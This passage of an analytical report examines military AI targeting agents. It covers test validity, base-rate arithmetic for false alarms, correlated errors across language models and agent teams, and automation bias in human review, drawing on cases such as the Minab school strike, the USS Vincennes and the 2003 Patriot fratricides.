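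*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes a "living" safety case, with timestamped evidence and comparisons between each new version and the last. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a study-group report from December 2025, recommends that armed forces keep monitoring, retesting and reapproving AI systems after deployment.

Little research examines how long test results stay valid. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, sorted 262 papers on validating agents by main concern, assigning 105 to behaviour and only 14 to validity over time. A single reviewer selected the papers, and the count shows how much attention each concern received, not the quality of the work, but the difference is large.

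### The objection that testing is too slow for war

The Pentagon's leadership thinks delay is the greater danger. Defense Secretary Hegseth told commanders that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", according to Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*. His department's AI strategy set up a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. The law firm Holland & Knight explains in *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) that testing and certification are among the possible "blockers".

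A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026, brings the testing of advanced models inside the national security agencies and makes assurance a term of their contracts, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. But it also requires agencies to deploy new models within a month, and it does not assign the assurance work to an office or fund it, according to an analysis in War on the Rocks.

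A monthly cycle would put heavy pressure on the commander in the strait, whose approval lapses with every new model. Waiting can also be dangerous in a war. If the opponent starts using a new type of decoy that only the new model recognises, the ships remain exposed during each week of testing.

Supporters of tested limits can reply that testing happens before the system goes to sea, so it doesn't add to the time a captain needs to decide. Much of it can also be automated. If each of the 600 trials takes 10 minutes in simulation, all of them would take 100 hours on one computer, or five hours on 20. In the meantime, the force could keep using the old model, or let the new one flag decoys but not yet label anything harmless.

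Developers also do not need to repeat full certification after each update. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a white paper on bringing civilian research into defence software, acknowledges that full recertification after every patch cannot keep pace with weekly updates. It cites a civilian tool that produces a timestamped record of the evidence whenever the software changes, so that an official can see what changed and why. Such a record helps with declared updates but would not reveal a change in an agent's memory.

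Some of the work remains slow because people have to design realistic cases, test the system with crews and investigate surprising results. The Pentagon has cut its operational test office in half, according to Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. She told DefenseScoop, for *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, that proper testing and risk assessment usually take much longer than the Pentagon had allowed for four contracts with AI companies. Part of the delay that officials complain about may therefore come from a shortage of testers.

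A commander in an emergency may still decide to use a system before the tests are complete. An assurance case doesn't prevent this, but it identifies which claims lack evidence and who accepted the risk.

### The objection that nobody can verify these systems

Some critics fear that tests will make unreliable systems look respectable. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) accuses AI developers of "safety revisionism", or replacing traditional safety methods with vaguely defined ones that lower the standard for military use. It calls for general-purpose models to meet the same established risk thresholds as other safety-critical and defence systems. In a statement from the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf also warned of the "erosion of tried-and-true evaluation approaches".

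Tests may also measure the wrong thing. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argued in *Mind the Gap* that the debate about foundation models had focused on whether they could help someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and had neglected their current use in surveillance and targeting. A model could pass every test for dangerous chemical knowledge even if no one had measured how often it mistakes a warship for a trawler.

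Narrow claims answer part of this criticism. A test can disprove a claim such as "fewer than 1 in 200 warships in this strait", and a force can set the threshold as strictly as it would for older equipment. If the evidence falls short, the assurance case gives the authority a reason to refuse. The Belfer Center report goes further and recommends stopping development of any system that engineers cannot bring into compliance with international law.

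Outsiders may still be unable to check the evidence. The AI Now Institute's *Safety and War* asks whether independent assessors can adequately verify such systems when companies keep so much secret and the models are so hard to interpret. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), a paper on securing agentic systems, points out that AI tools may also select, summarise or produce the evidence. If the team in the strait chose which of its own logs the testers read, its test record would be worth very little. The test office would need the complete logs, and procurement contracts would have to guarantee access to them.

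Tested limits would not satisfy Davidovic either, because agents that passed every test would still choose the evidence on which a commander acts.

Staff may also come to use the agents outside the conditions they were approved for. They may remember that the team "passed" and forget that it passed only in daylight, or a commander may extend the 90-day limit mid-campaign because the ships depend on the system. Software can enforce some of the limits by refusing to label vessels at night or after the expiry date. It makes a large difference whether permission ends by default, because an officer who must sign a renewal has to look at the evidence again or knowingly sign without doing so, while a busy staff can let a permission that continues until someone objects run indefinitely.

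## How often agents would classify a threat wrongly

Testers measure how well an agent recognises threats and how often it mistakes harmless objects for threats. A commander who receives a warning needs to know how likely it is to be right, which depends on both measurements and on how rare the threat is.

The detection rate is the share of real threats that the agent flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless objects that it flags. The base rate is the share of observed objects that are real threats.

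### Ten launchers among 10,000 vehicles

Suppose an agent examines 10,000 vehicles on an opponent's roads, and 10 of them are missile launchers. The agent detects 95 percent of launchers and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other vehicles. On average:

- 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 launchers flagged
- 9,990 × 0.01 = 99.9 other vehicles flagged
- 9.5 ÷ (9.5 + 99.9) = 8.7 percent of the flags are launchers

The agent flags about 109 vehicles, and roughly 100 of them are trucks, buses or tankers, even though it classifies 99 percent of all the vehicles correctly. An agent that never flagged anything would classify 99.9 percent correctly, so overall accuracy is close to useless as a measure when threats are rare.

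The same agent would do much better at a garrison where 10 of 100 vehicles are launchers. On average, it would flag 9.5 launchers and 0.9 other vehicles, so 91 percent of its flags would be right. In a test with equal numbers of launchers and trucks, the figure would be 99 percent. A supplier could quote that figure honestly, but a commander would learn very little from it about how the agent would perform on an open road network.

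To improve the warnings on the open roads, developers would have to reduce false alarms. If the agent found all 10 launchers but still flagged 1 percent of the rest, only 9 percent of its flags would be right. With the original detection rate but a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, 49 percent would be right.

### A second agent that must agree

A command could add a second agent instead of improving the first. Suppose the second agent has the same rates and checks every vehicle the first one flags, and the team issues a warning only when both agree.

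If the agents' errors are independent, the second agent confirms 95 percent of the 9.5 launchers and 1 percent of the 99.9 other vehicles. That leaves 9.0 launchers and 1.0 other vehicle, so 90 percent of the warnings are right.

Suppose the second agent copies the first agent's answer half the time and judges for itself otherwise. It then confirms 97.5 percent of the flagged launchers (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95) and 50.5 percent of the other flagged vehicles (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01). About 50 false alarms remain, and only 16 percent of the warnings are correct.

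| Arrangement | Launchers flagged | Other vehicles flagged | Share of flags that are launchers | Launchers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 9.5 | 99.9 | 8.7% | 0.5 |
| Two agents, independent errors | 9.0 | 1.0 | 90% | 1.0 |
| Two agents, second copies half the time | 9.3 | 50.5 | 16% | 0.7 |

Even a little copying would make the warnings much less reliable. If the second agent copied only one answer in ten, about 11 false alarms would remain and 45 percent of the warnings would be right, half the share for independent agents.

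Requiring both agents to agree also doubles the number of missed launchers, from 0.5 to 1.0, if their errors are independent. A missed threat can be deadly. On March 1, 2026, an Iranian drone killed six US Army reservists at a command post in Kuwait. An Army investigation found that the drone had gone undetected, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*. The case is not evidence about AI, but a command that remembered it might prefer a team that warns when either agent flags something. With independent errors, such a team would miss only one launcher in 400, but it would raise about 199 false alarms, and fewer than 5 percent of its warnings would be right.

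### How often language models share mistakes

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025) distinguishes two ways agents can reach the same wrong answer. In conformity bias, agents reinforce one another's errors instead of checking them, while in monoculture collapse, agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs. A military command can reduce conformity bias by hiding the first agent's answer from the second, but this would not help with monoculture collapse, because the two agents would make the same mistake separately.

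There seems to be no public measurement of how often two military agents share a false alarm. The nearest evidence comes from language models answering test questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models on one set of benchmark results and 71 on another, and found that when two models were both wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer. Two models that picked wrong answers at random on a four-option question would match a third of the time, but two related versions of Meta's Llama matched on 97 percent of the questions that both got wrong. A Google model and one from the company Writer matched on more than 99 percent, although neither company had publicly described a connection between the two models.

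The same study found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. So a force that bought the best model from each of two suppliers might find that both models err on the same cases more often than it expected.

Having many models vote doesn't necessarily prevent wrong classifications. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. If 15 models were each right 75 percent of the time and their errors were unrelated, a majority would be right about 98 percent of the time. At least one of the 15 models had the correct answer on 98.4 percent of the questions, but that answer often didn't win the vote.

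The choice of models, however, greatly affects how often two of them make the same mistake. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) tested four pairs of models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, with five runs per model. When at least one model in a pair was wrong, both gave the same wrong answer 46.5 percent of the time in the pair with the most overlap and 2.1 percent of the time in the pair with the least.

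Those figures can be applied to the launcher example, where each agent alone would wrongly flag about 100 vehicles. With an overlap of 46.5 percent, the two agents would share about 63 false alarms, and 13 percent of their joint warnings would be right. With an overlap of 2.1 percent, they would share about four, and 69 percent would be right. Tests on science questions are a poor guide to how agents identify trucks, so neither figure is a forecast. A force could measure the overlap for its own agents by running both on the same labelled images, and it would need to do so before treating their agreement as confirmation.

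An opponent can also create shared errors on purpose. Suppose 20 of the 9,990 other vehicles are decoys good enough to fool any agent that looks at the same images. Two agents whose errors are otherwise independent would both flag 9 launchers, 1 ordinary truck and 20 decoys, and the share of correct warnings would fall from 90 percent to 30 percent. A different model would not help much, but a different sensor might, such as a thermal camera that showed the decoys had no warm engines.

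### Four ways a team can fail

The launcher team has only two agents and one rule. Larger teams can also fail in ways that have little to do with any one agent's error rate, and Richard and colleagues describe four of these.

Sometimes a team of agents behaves in a way that testers cannot trace to any one agent. Suppose one agent requests another look at every vehicle with an uncertain label, and a second agent treats repeated looks as a sign that a vehicle is important. Together they could classify an ordinary truck as a suspected launcher without either misreading an image.

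Valid outputs can also conflict. Richard and colleagues describe a planning system in which one agent plans supplies, one plans strikes, and one decides where to collect intelligence. Each produces a sound plan, but the plans assume different positions for the force and different timelines. To illustrate with invented details, the strike plan might have aircraft leave a northern base on Tuesday, while the supply plan delivers their fuel on Wednesday. The intelligence plan might send a drone over the target on Sunday because its agent assumed a strike on Monday. A tester who examined each plan separately would find nothing wrong. Human planners would probably have noticed the conflict when they talked to one another, but the orchestrator has replaced those conversations.

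An error can also come to look more certain as agents pass it on. For example, an image agent might report a "possible launcher". A second agent summarises this as "launcher reported near the bridge", and a third counts the report and the summary as two sources and writes "launcher confirmed". Separate validation agents at each handoff can reject malformed messages and record where each claim came from. Richard and colleagues note that such checks do not catch a message that is correctly formatted but false. The record of sources would be more useful here, because it would show that both "sources" go back to one image.

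The last problem is the way the agents are connected. Richard and colleagues cite research in which the choice of framework, the software that links the agents, affected performance about as much as the choice of model. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) has a mathematical model of this effect that treats an error somewhat like an infection. In simplified terms, β is the rate at which an agent picks up an error from a connected agent, and δ is the rate at which agents drop the error again. ρ depends on the pattern of connections and is larger when there are more of them. An error starts to spread if β × ρ is greater than δ.

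For five agents with β = 0.1 and δ = 0.3, the same error can fade or spread depending on which agents exchange messages. If four of them exchange messages only with the fifth, an orchestrator, ρ is 2, so β × ρ is 0.2, which is below δ, and the error fades. If all five exchange messages with one another, ρ is 4, so β × ρ is 0.4, which is above δ, and the error spreads.

The model closely matched the spread of errors observed in several layouts. The results for the layout with a central orchestrator are less reassuring than the example. The best fit there had δ at zero, so agents did not drop the error once they had picked it up, and it eventually reached the whole team. When δ is zero, even a few connections let an error spread. An orchestrator therefore limits errors only if it or another part of the team corrects them.

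### Teams compared with a single agent

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) works out how errors accumulate when agents handle separate parts of a task and one error spoils the result. Suppose ten agents each have a 2 percent chance of error. The chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18 percent, about nine times the rate for one agent. If an orchestrator catches three errors out of four, the chance that an error gets through falls to about 5 percent.

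This comparison is somewhat unfair to teams. A single agent that did all ten parts, with the same 2 percent chance of error on each, would also fail 18 percent of the time. A fair test would compare a single agent with a team on the whole task.

The same paper repeats two error amplification figures from earlier research, 17.2 for agents that work independently and 4.4 for teams with central coordination. The 17.2 figure can be a ratio of failure rates only if the single agent fails less than 6 percent of the time, because no team can fail more than 100 percent of the time. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) uses two measures. One divides the team's error rate by the single agent's, and the other estimates how much extra computing work coordination failures cause. A figure as high as 17 may well be the second kind, so it is not good evidence that a team would misclassify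 17 times as many vehicles.

Cooperating agents have also performed well. *LLM-Enabled Multi-Agent Systems* (Renney, Nethercott and colleagues, 2026) describes Kearney's study *Bots of the SoCs*, which compared several arrangements of agents on a standard dataset for security operations centres, the offices that watch computer networks for intruders. The best arrangement performed about as well as a junior cyber analyst. That is good enough to be useful for sorting alerts, though a typical team of agents would probably do worse than the best of several arrangements.

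Renney and colleagues also ran three pilots, in telecommunications security, heritage asset management, and customer service for a utility. They had prototypes within two weeks and systems ready for a pilot within a month. These results concern the speed of development more than accuracy. Most of the team works for a consultancy.

None of these experiments appears to have used a military task, though the cyber study comes closest. Still, the calculations and experiments suggest that a second agent helps most when it has evidence the first one lacks, such as a radar image of a site that cloud hides from the camera. It adds little when it runs a similar model on the same image.

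### Accuracy in the field

Public figures for target recognition are scarce. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60 percent of the time. It also cites a Ukrainian drone developer, who says automatic targeting succeeds on fewer than half of targets because of camouflage. Both figures are far below the 95 percent in the launcher example.

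It matters a great deal whether "60 percent" is a detection rate or the share of Maven's labels that are correct. If it is a detection rate, and the false-alarm rate is still 1 percent, the agent finds six of the ten launchers and flags about 100 other vehicles, so fewer than 6 percent of its flags are right. If it is the share of correct labels, the warnings are much more trustworthy than in the example, but the figure doesn't show how many launchers Maven misses. Kraus's report that more than half of Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong also concerns the share of correct labels.

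Probasco also reported that soldiers in the Scarlet Dragon exercises noticed algorithms performing worse when the weather changed. Suppose fog left the detection rate at 95 percent but raised the false-alarm rate from 1 to 3 percent. The agent would then flag about 300 harmless vehicles, and only 3 percent of its flags would be right, but an average over a whole year would not show this drop in accuracy.

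The effect of deception is harder to measure because opponents adapt. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn about false sensor signals but give no failure rate for them. Camouflage mainly lowers the detection rate, while decoys mainly produce false alarms. A force could test its agents on captured decoys, but the opponent may have better ones by the next battle.

A useful public record would give the detection rate, the false-alarm rate and the base rate for the same set of objects, separately for clear and poor weather. Armed forces have a good reason to withhold some of these figures, because an opponent who knew which camouflage worked would use more of it. But without all three rates, outsiders cannot calculate how often Maven's warnings are right.

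### The school in Minab

An image model can also label an object correctly while the command is wrong about its purpose. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children.

Pentagon investigators have examined the strike but have not published their report. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Hegseth planned to withhold it until after the elections. Officially, the Pentagon said the investigation was still under way. Members of Congress have proposed provisions to force the report's release. On November 22, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian news item that draws on The Atlantic,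 reported that the Pentagon had still not given the causes.

The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) gives the fullest account, which comes from unnamed officials involved in the investigation. Other newspapers report the same details but attribute them to Bloomberg, so their reports are not independent confirmation.

According to these officials, the error began years before the war. The school's site had once been part of a military compound, and the main US targeting database still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Commercial satellite images show that walls separated the school from the base by 2017, and a 2018 image shows painted walls and a soccer pitch. One analyst recorded changes in 2019, but in a system that wasn't connected to the main database.

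The site then went into Maven with its old classification and came out among the recommended targets for the first day. Staff had once needed hours to prepare such target lists, but Maven cut much of the work to minutes. The administration's demand for an overwhelming first strike also left less time for review. Hegseth's cuts had reduced Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and nobody from that team reviewed the site. It is unclear whether such a review would have caught the error.

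The officials said that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on the AI in Maven. For reasons that remain unclear, those staff expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. These accounts could both be true, since the software may have worked as designed while its users assumed it made a check that it did not.

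In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had not taken every possible step to confirm that the building was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence", as the Los Angeles Times reported. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. It reached the same conclusion about a strike in Lamerd that killed 22 people. Its report is not binding. The duty to verify a target applies whether a person or a program proposed it, so these findings do not establish how much AI contributed.

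If the officials are right, AI contributed to the Minab school strike by moving a wrong database entry quickly towards an attack, and because some staff trusted it to catch such errors. As The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out, the available reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. The reporting also does not show that image recognition mistook the school for a barracks, or that a team of language-model agents took part.

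Maven's error rate can't be calculated from the strike either, because one known mistake among the campaign's 13,000 targets gives only a minimum number of errors.

The case does show a weakness in adding a second agent. Maven combines many data sources, but a second agent that looked up the site in the same database would have found the same wrong classification and agreed, even if it ran on a different model. An agent that compared the entry with recent satellite images, or with the analyst's note from 2019, might have disagreed.

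After the strike, Palantir added a function roughly like this to Maven. It rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies, but there is no public figure for how many it misses.

The base rate matters less for this use because a false alarm only means that an analyst looks at a satellite image again, whereas a false alarm that marks a vehicle for attack can kill the people in it. Suppose 5 of 1,000 targets have an outdated classification, and the check finds 80 percent of them and wrongly flags 2 percent of the others. It flags 4 outdated targets and about 20 correctly classified ones, so only one flag in six is right. But 24 sites are few enough for analysts to examine before a planned campaign begins.

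## Whether a human reviewer can catch the errors

The check that Palantir added to Maven flags inconsistent intelligence, but an analyst still has to decide whether each flag is right. To catch an agent's mistake, a reviewer needs an accurate idea of what the agent did, information from a source other than the agent, enough time, and the authority to refuse.

Suppose an agent labels a truck near a bridge as a missile launcher, and an officer must approve the label. The officer has a fair chance of catching a mistake if the agent's log shows that it looked at only one image, a radar image of the same site is available, and the decision can wait ten minutes. If there is no radar image, or the officer has only ten seconds and can't open it, the officer can only judge whether the agent's explanation sounds plausible.

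A reviewer's authority can be weak in practice even when the rules grant it. An essay on The Cove, an Australian Army website, describes a hypothetical commander who has trained beside an AI adviser for years but has known the unit's intelligence officer, a young captain, for only weeks or months. The essay predicts that such a commander would rely more and more on the AI and less on the staff. A captain in that position might well hesitate to object.

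### Automation bias and passive monitoring

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. An officer who approves the wrong label on the truck makes an error of commission, while one who overlooks a real launcher because the agent flagged nothing makes an error of omission. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when one has good reason to trust it.

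People also lose track of a situation when they only watch a machine handle it. Richard and colleagues cite research showing that more automation improves routine performance and often lowers workload, but that people recover more slowly when the automation fails, because they notice the failure later and need time to work out what is happening before they can act. In studies of people supervising vehicles remotely, the time available was one of the strongest predictors of how well they took over, and it often mattered more than experience.

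More accurate software can make an officer less likely to catch any particular error, even though the total number of errors may fall. If an agent is wrong once in 20 recommendations, an officer who reviews 50 a day will see two or three mistakes daily. If it is wrong once in 1,000, the officer will see about one mistake every 20 days and get little practice at finding them.

The officer may not learn about the missed errors either. Annett and Giordano warn that commands may judge an operation's results through the same data systems that informed the decision. If the software that mislabelled the truck also assesses the strike, it may record the truck as a destroyed launcher, and the officer will trust the software a little more next time.

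Explanations from the software do not reliably help reviewers catch errors. Richard and colleagues report that such explanations can increase over-reliance, especially when they are hard to follow or only make an answer seem more plausible.

### Experiments with AI advice

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each participant saw ten partly obscured aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each one was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, the participant then received advice from a human analyst or an AI and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right or wrong.

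People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had an estimated 20 percent chance of changing an answer after AI advice. The estimate rose to 25 percent among people with somewhat more background and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to beginners who know enough to feel confident but not enough to recognise AI's limits. However, these rates combine good and bad advice, so they include switches to the right answer, which are a good use of the AI.

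In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check each aircraft against a guide, cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer an estimated 8.3 percent of the time, compared with 18.2 percent for the civilians. These estimates are adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI.

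The cadets also changed their answers more often when they heard that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 percent of the time) than when they heard it was still being tested (4.6 percent). The civilians changed theirs at nearly the same rate in both cases. The cadets' caution was sensible, but it depends on accurate information about what the tests covered.

The study also reports that both groups rejected the AI's correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, which would make needless distrust much more common than blind trust. This figure probably exaggerates the distrust. The cadets played 1,180 easier rounds. If they received AI advice in about 44 percent of these, as they did across all rounds, that would be about 519 rounds, almost exactly the 516 trials in the analysis. The analysis therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet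 who kept a correct answer after the AI agreed with it would then count as having rejected correct advice. For a similar reason, 8.3 percent may understate how often cadets abandoned a right answer because of wrong advice.

The cadets could see the aircraft themselves, which an officer reviewing an agent's work might not be able to do. The experiment also tested only errors of commission. The results are encouraging for future officers who can see a picture, but they do not show how those officers would do with an agent's written summary.

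Results were much worse in an experiment that showed the AI's answer and the object together. In *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2025), 17 people viewed the ground from a simulated drone in virtual reality. The colour of a marker over each object showed whether the AI had classified it as a target, and participants had 2.5 seconds to give their own answer. In dim light, they were right about 84 percent of the time overall, but only 43.5 percent of the time when the marker was wrong.

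The researchers then combined the recorded answers into simulated group votes. The majority vote of eight people was right 99 percent of the time when the marker was right and about 43 percent when it was wrong. Voting could not correct the error because everyone had seen the same wrong marker. Giving more weight to people who felt confident raised the 43 percent to only 54 percent, and weighting the votes by brain signals recorded before each answer raised it to 68 percent. The best member of a group would have been right about 83 percent of the time, so the vote overruled some people who had correctly resisted the marker.

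Artificial tasks may exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found this bias and four that did not. The four that did not find it had all tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. Among the nine that did, the studies that also tested experts on such tasks found much weaker evidence. Five of the nine had recruited participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where workers have reason to finish tasks quickly. An officer reviewing targets has expertise and a real stake in the answer, but may also have to hurry.

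### One person and many drones

A person supervising a team of agents has to divide attention among them. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and viewers had to report its colour. They were less accurate when the number of drones had jumped by eight or more since the previous clip than on clips of the same size when the number had not changed. Smaller jumps had little consistent effect.

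In field exercises for the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, a single commander ran missions with a swarm of 100 ground and air robots. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, report that the commander's estimated workload often crossed the threshold for overload, but the commander still completed the missions. Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* adds that each overload lasted only a few minutes. The commander chose a "play" for the swarm, as a quarterback does, and the robots steered themselves.

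A commander can choose a play without checking what each robot reports. If each of the 100 robots had sent back a label such as "armed man" or "civilian", the commander would have had to verify 100 labels while running the mission. Mistakes would have been especially easy to miss during a few minutes of overload.

An agent that advises the operator seems to help a little. In an experiment reported in *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025), operators with such an agent searched more of the area and thought they could manage 7.5 drones, compared with 6.8 without it. The drone estimates measure the operators' confidence, and the agent also gave them additional tasks.

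### The Vincennes and the Patriots

Official inquiries examined two earlier disasters in which people made decisions with highly automated air defences. In 1988 a US Navy crew misread correct data, and in 2003 US Army crews relied on a wrong classification.

On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield with both civilian and military traffic. The ship's Aegis defence system had data on the plane's altitude, speed and bearing. The airliner was flying slowly and climbing, but the crew concluded that it was a fighter descending to attack. Captain Will Rogers ordered two missiles fired, killing all 290 people on the airliner. The inquiry blamed the crew's misinterpretation of the Aegis data, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*.

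A confusing numbering system contributed to the mistake. Rogers asked about the contact by its computer-generated number, 4474, and heard that it was descending at 450 knots. The answer was correct for a US Navy jet, because the computer had by then given that number to the jet and was tracking the airliner under another one, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*.

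Kahn and colleagues cite the Vincennes as a case of algorithm aversion, in which the crew rejected the Aegis system's identification of an aircraft as an airliner. The Navy's history suggests a different problem, because Rogers asked for the system's data and received data about the wrong aircraft.

Captain Carlson of a nearby ship, the USS Sides, judged from his ship's data that the contact was an airliner. He assumed that the Vincennes had better information and did not report his assessment. Adm. William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* that Rogers wanted clear evidence that the plane had not come to join the fight and never received it. Carlson's assessment might have provided that evidence. The Pentagon later promised to modify the displays and give Aegis operators psychological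 tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* recounts a third incident, in which a Patriot system mistakenly tracked another US fighter and the fighter bombed a radar in response. The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a battery misidentified it as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and fired. The Register (2004) reported British findings that the troops were inexperienced, relied heavily on technology and lacked equipment that could have helped them recognise the aircraft as friendly.

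The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, reviewed the Patriot's performance. MIT Technology Review reported that the panel described the operating protocol as "largely automatic". According to SpaceNews, the panel thought the troops should have had a greater role in choosing targets. It also criticised the identification systems and the failure to combine the Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors.

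The crews were poorly prepared for a greater role. For 12 years the Army had trained Patriot officers to concentrate on ballistic missiles, and some of their skills in tracking aircraft had weakened, according to an Army briefing in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* reports that the weakness in identification was "not exactly a surprise" to the panel. Trainers could therefore have warned the crews about it.

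The panel still called the Patriot a "substantial success", because it had shot down eight or nine Iraqi missiles. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18 percent of the Patriot's engagements, which corresponds to two aircraft in 11 engagements.

Requiring human approval would not have saved Flight 655, because a person made the decision to fire. A different display or a rule requiring nearby ships to report conflicting assessments might have saved it. A greater human role might have saved the Tornado, but only if the operator had reason to doubt the label, such as a flight plan or a report from another radar. An operator who saw only "anti-radiation missile" would probably have approved the shot, since such a missile could destroy the battery's radar within moments.

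### Twenty seconds in Gaza

In the best-known press accounts of hurried review, Israeli officers spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender flagged. At that pace, one officer could review 180 people an hour. Twenty seconds might be enough to look at a name and a few details, but not to compare phone records with an informant's report.

The Israeli army rejects this account and says its rules require analysts to verify each target independently. The officers who spoke to journalists were describing what they did, so both accounts could be accurate if staff did not follow the rules.

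Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong. They attribute the results to the confidence levels Israeli commanders were willing to accept, citing a Washington Post article from December 2024. Their comment is a footnote in a study of another subject and relies on one article, so the question remains open.

If their explanation is right, commanders made much of the decision before any officer opened a file. Suppose 1,000 people score above 90, and the system is wrong about 5 percent of them. Another 2,000 score between 70 and 90, and it is wrong about 20 percent of those. A commander who lowers the cut-off from 90 to 70 triples the list and raises the number of wrongly listed people from 50 to 450. If the same officers must review the longer list in the same time, they have a third as much time for each person. Low cut-offs and hurried reviews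 could therefore have occurred together.

There appears to be no public record of when officers opened and closed each file. Such a record would show how long each file was open, though an officer can leave a file open without reading it.

### A thousand targets in a day

In the war with Iran, the United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. A single reviewer who checked 1,000 targets in that time without a break would have about 86 seconds for each. This calculation rests on invented assumptions, and other assumptions would give very different figures.

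| Assumption | Average time per target |
|---|---|
| One reviewer on duty | 86 seconds |
| Ten reviewers on duty at all times | 14 minutes |
| Ten on duty, and two of them must review each target separately | 7 minutes |
| Ten on duty, and half the targets arrive in the first four hours | 5 minutes during those hours |
| Ten on duty, and staff reviewed 800 of the targets before the war | 72 minutes for each of the other 200 |

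The number of strikes also excludes the targets that staff rejected. If ten reviewers rejected half of what they saw, they would have examined 2,000 candidates to approve 1,000, and the average time for each would fall from 14 minutes to seven. On the other hand, 30 aircraft shelters at one airbase may count as 30 targets, and an officer could review them together.

The 86-second figure therefore comes from simple division rather than a measurement of anyone's work. To replace it with a measurement, the Pentagon would have to release how many reviewers there were, when they worked, and how many targets planners had approved in advance.

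Early planning gives reviewers more time, but the evidence can go out of date before the strike. The school in Minab was on a target list for the first day of the war because of a years-old classification. Staff who reviewed such a target months ahead would still need a few minutes shortly before the strike to look at a recent image.

### Ways to improve review

A command could limit the number of items each reviewer handles. In one of Richard and colleagues' scenarios, a system continuously reassigns tasks to units, and its pace determines how many items each officer must monitor. With a limit, the pace would depend on how fast the officers can review. If ten officers each need ten minutes to review a target, they can review 60 an hour, and the software has to hold back any beyond that.

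The limit works only if targets stay unapproved until a person reviews them. In a planned air campaign, most targets can wait an hour. A crew whose ship is under missile attack can't leave the 61st missile waiting for review, so they have to do most of the checking in advance, when they decide what the system may fire at without further approval. Hunt and colleagues' results suggest that commands should also avoid sudden jumps in reviewers' workload, although the task in their study, counting coloured drones, is much simpler than judging targets.

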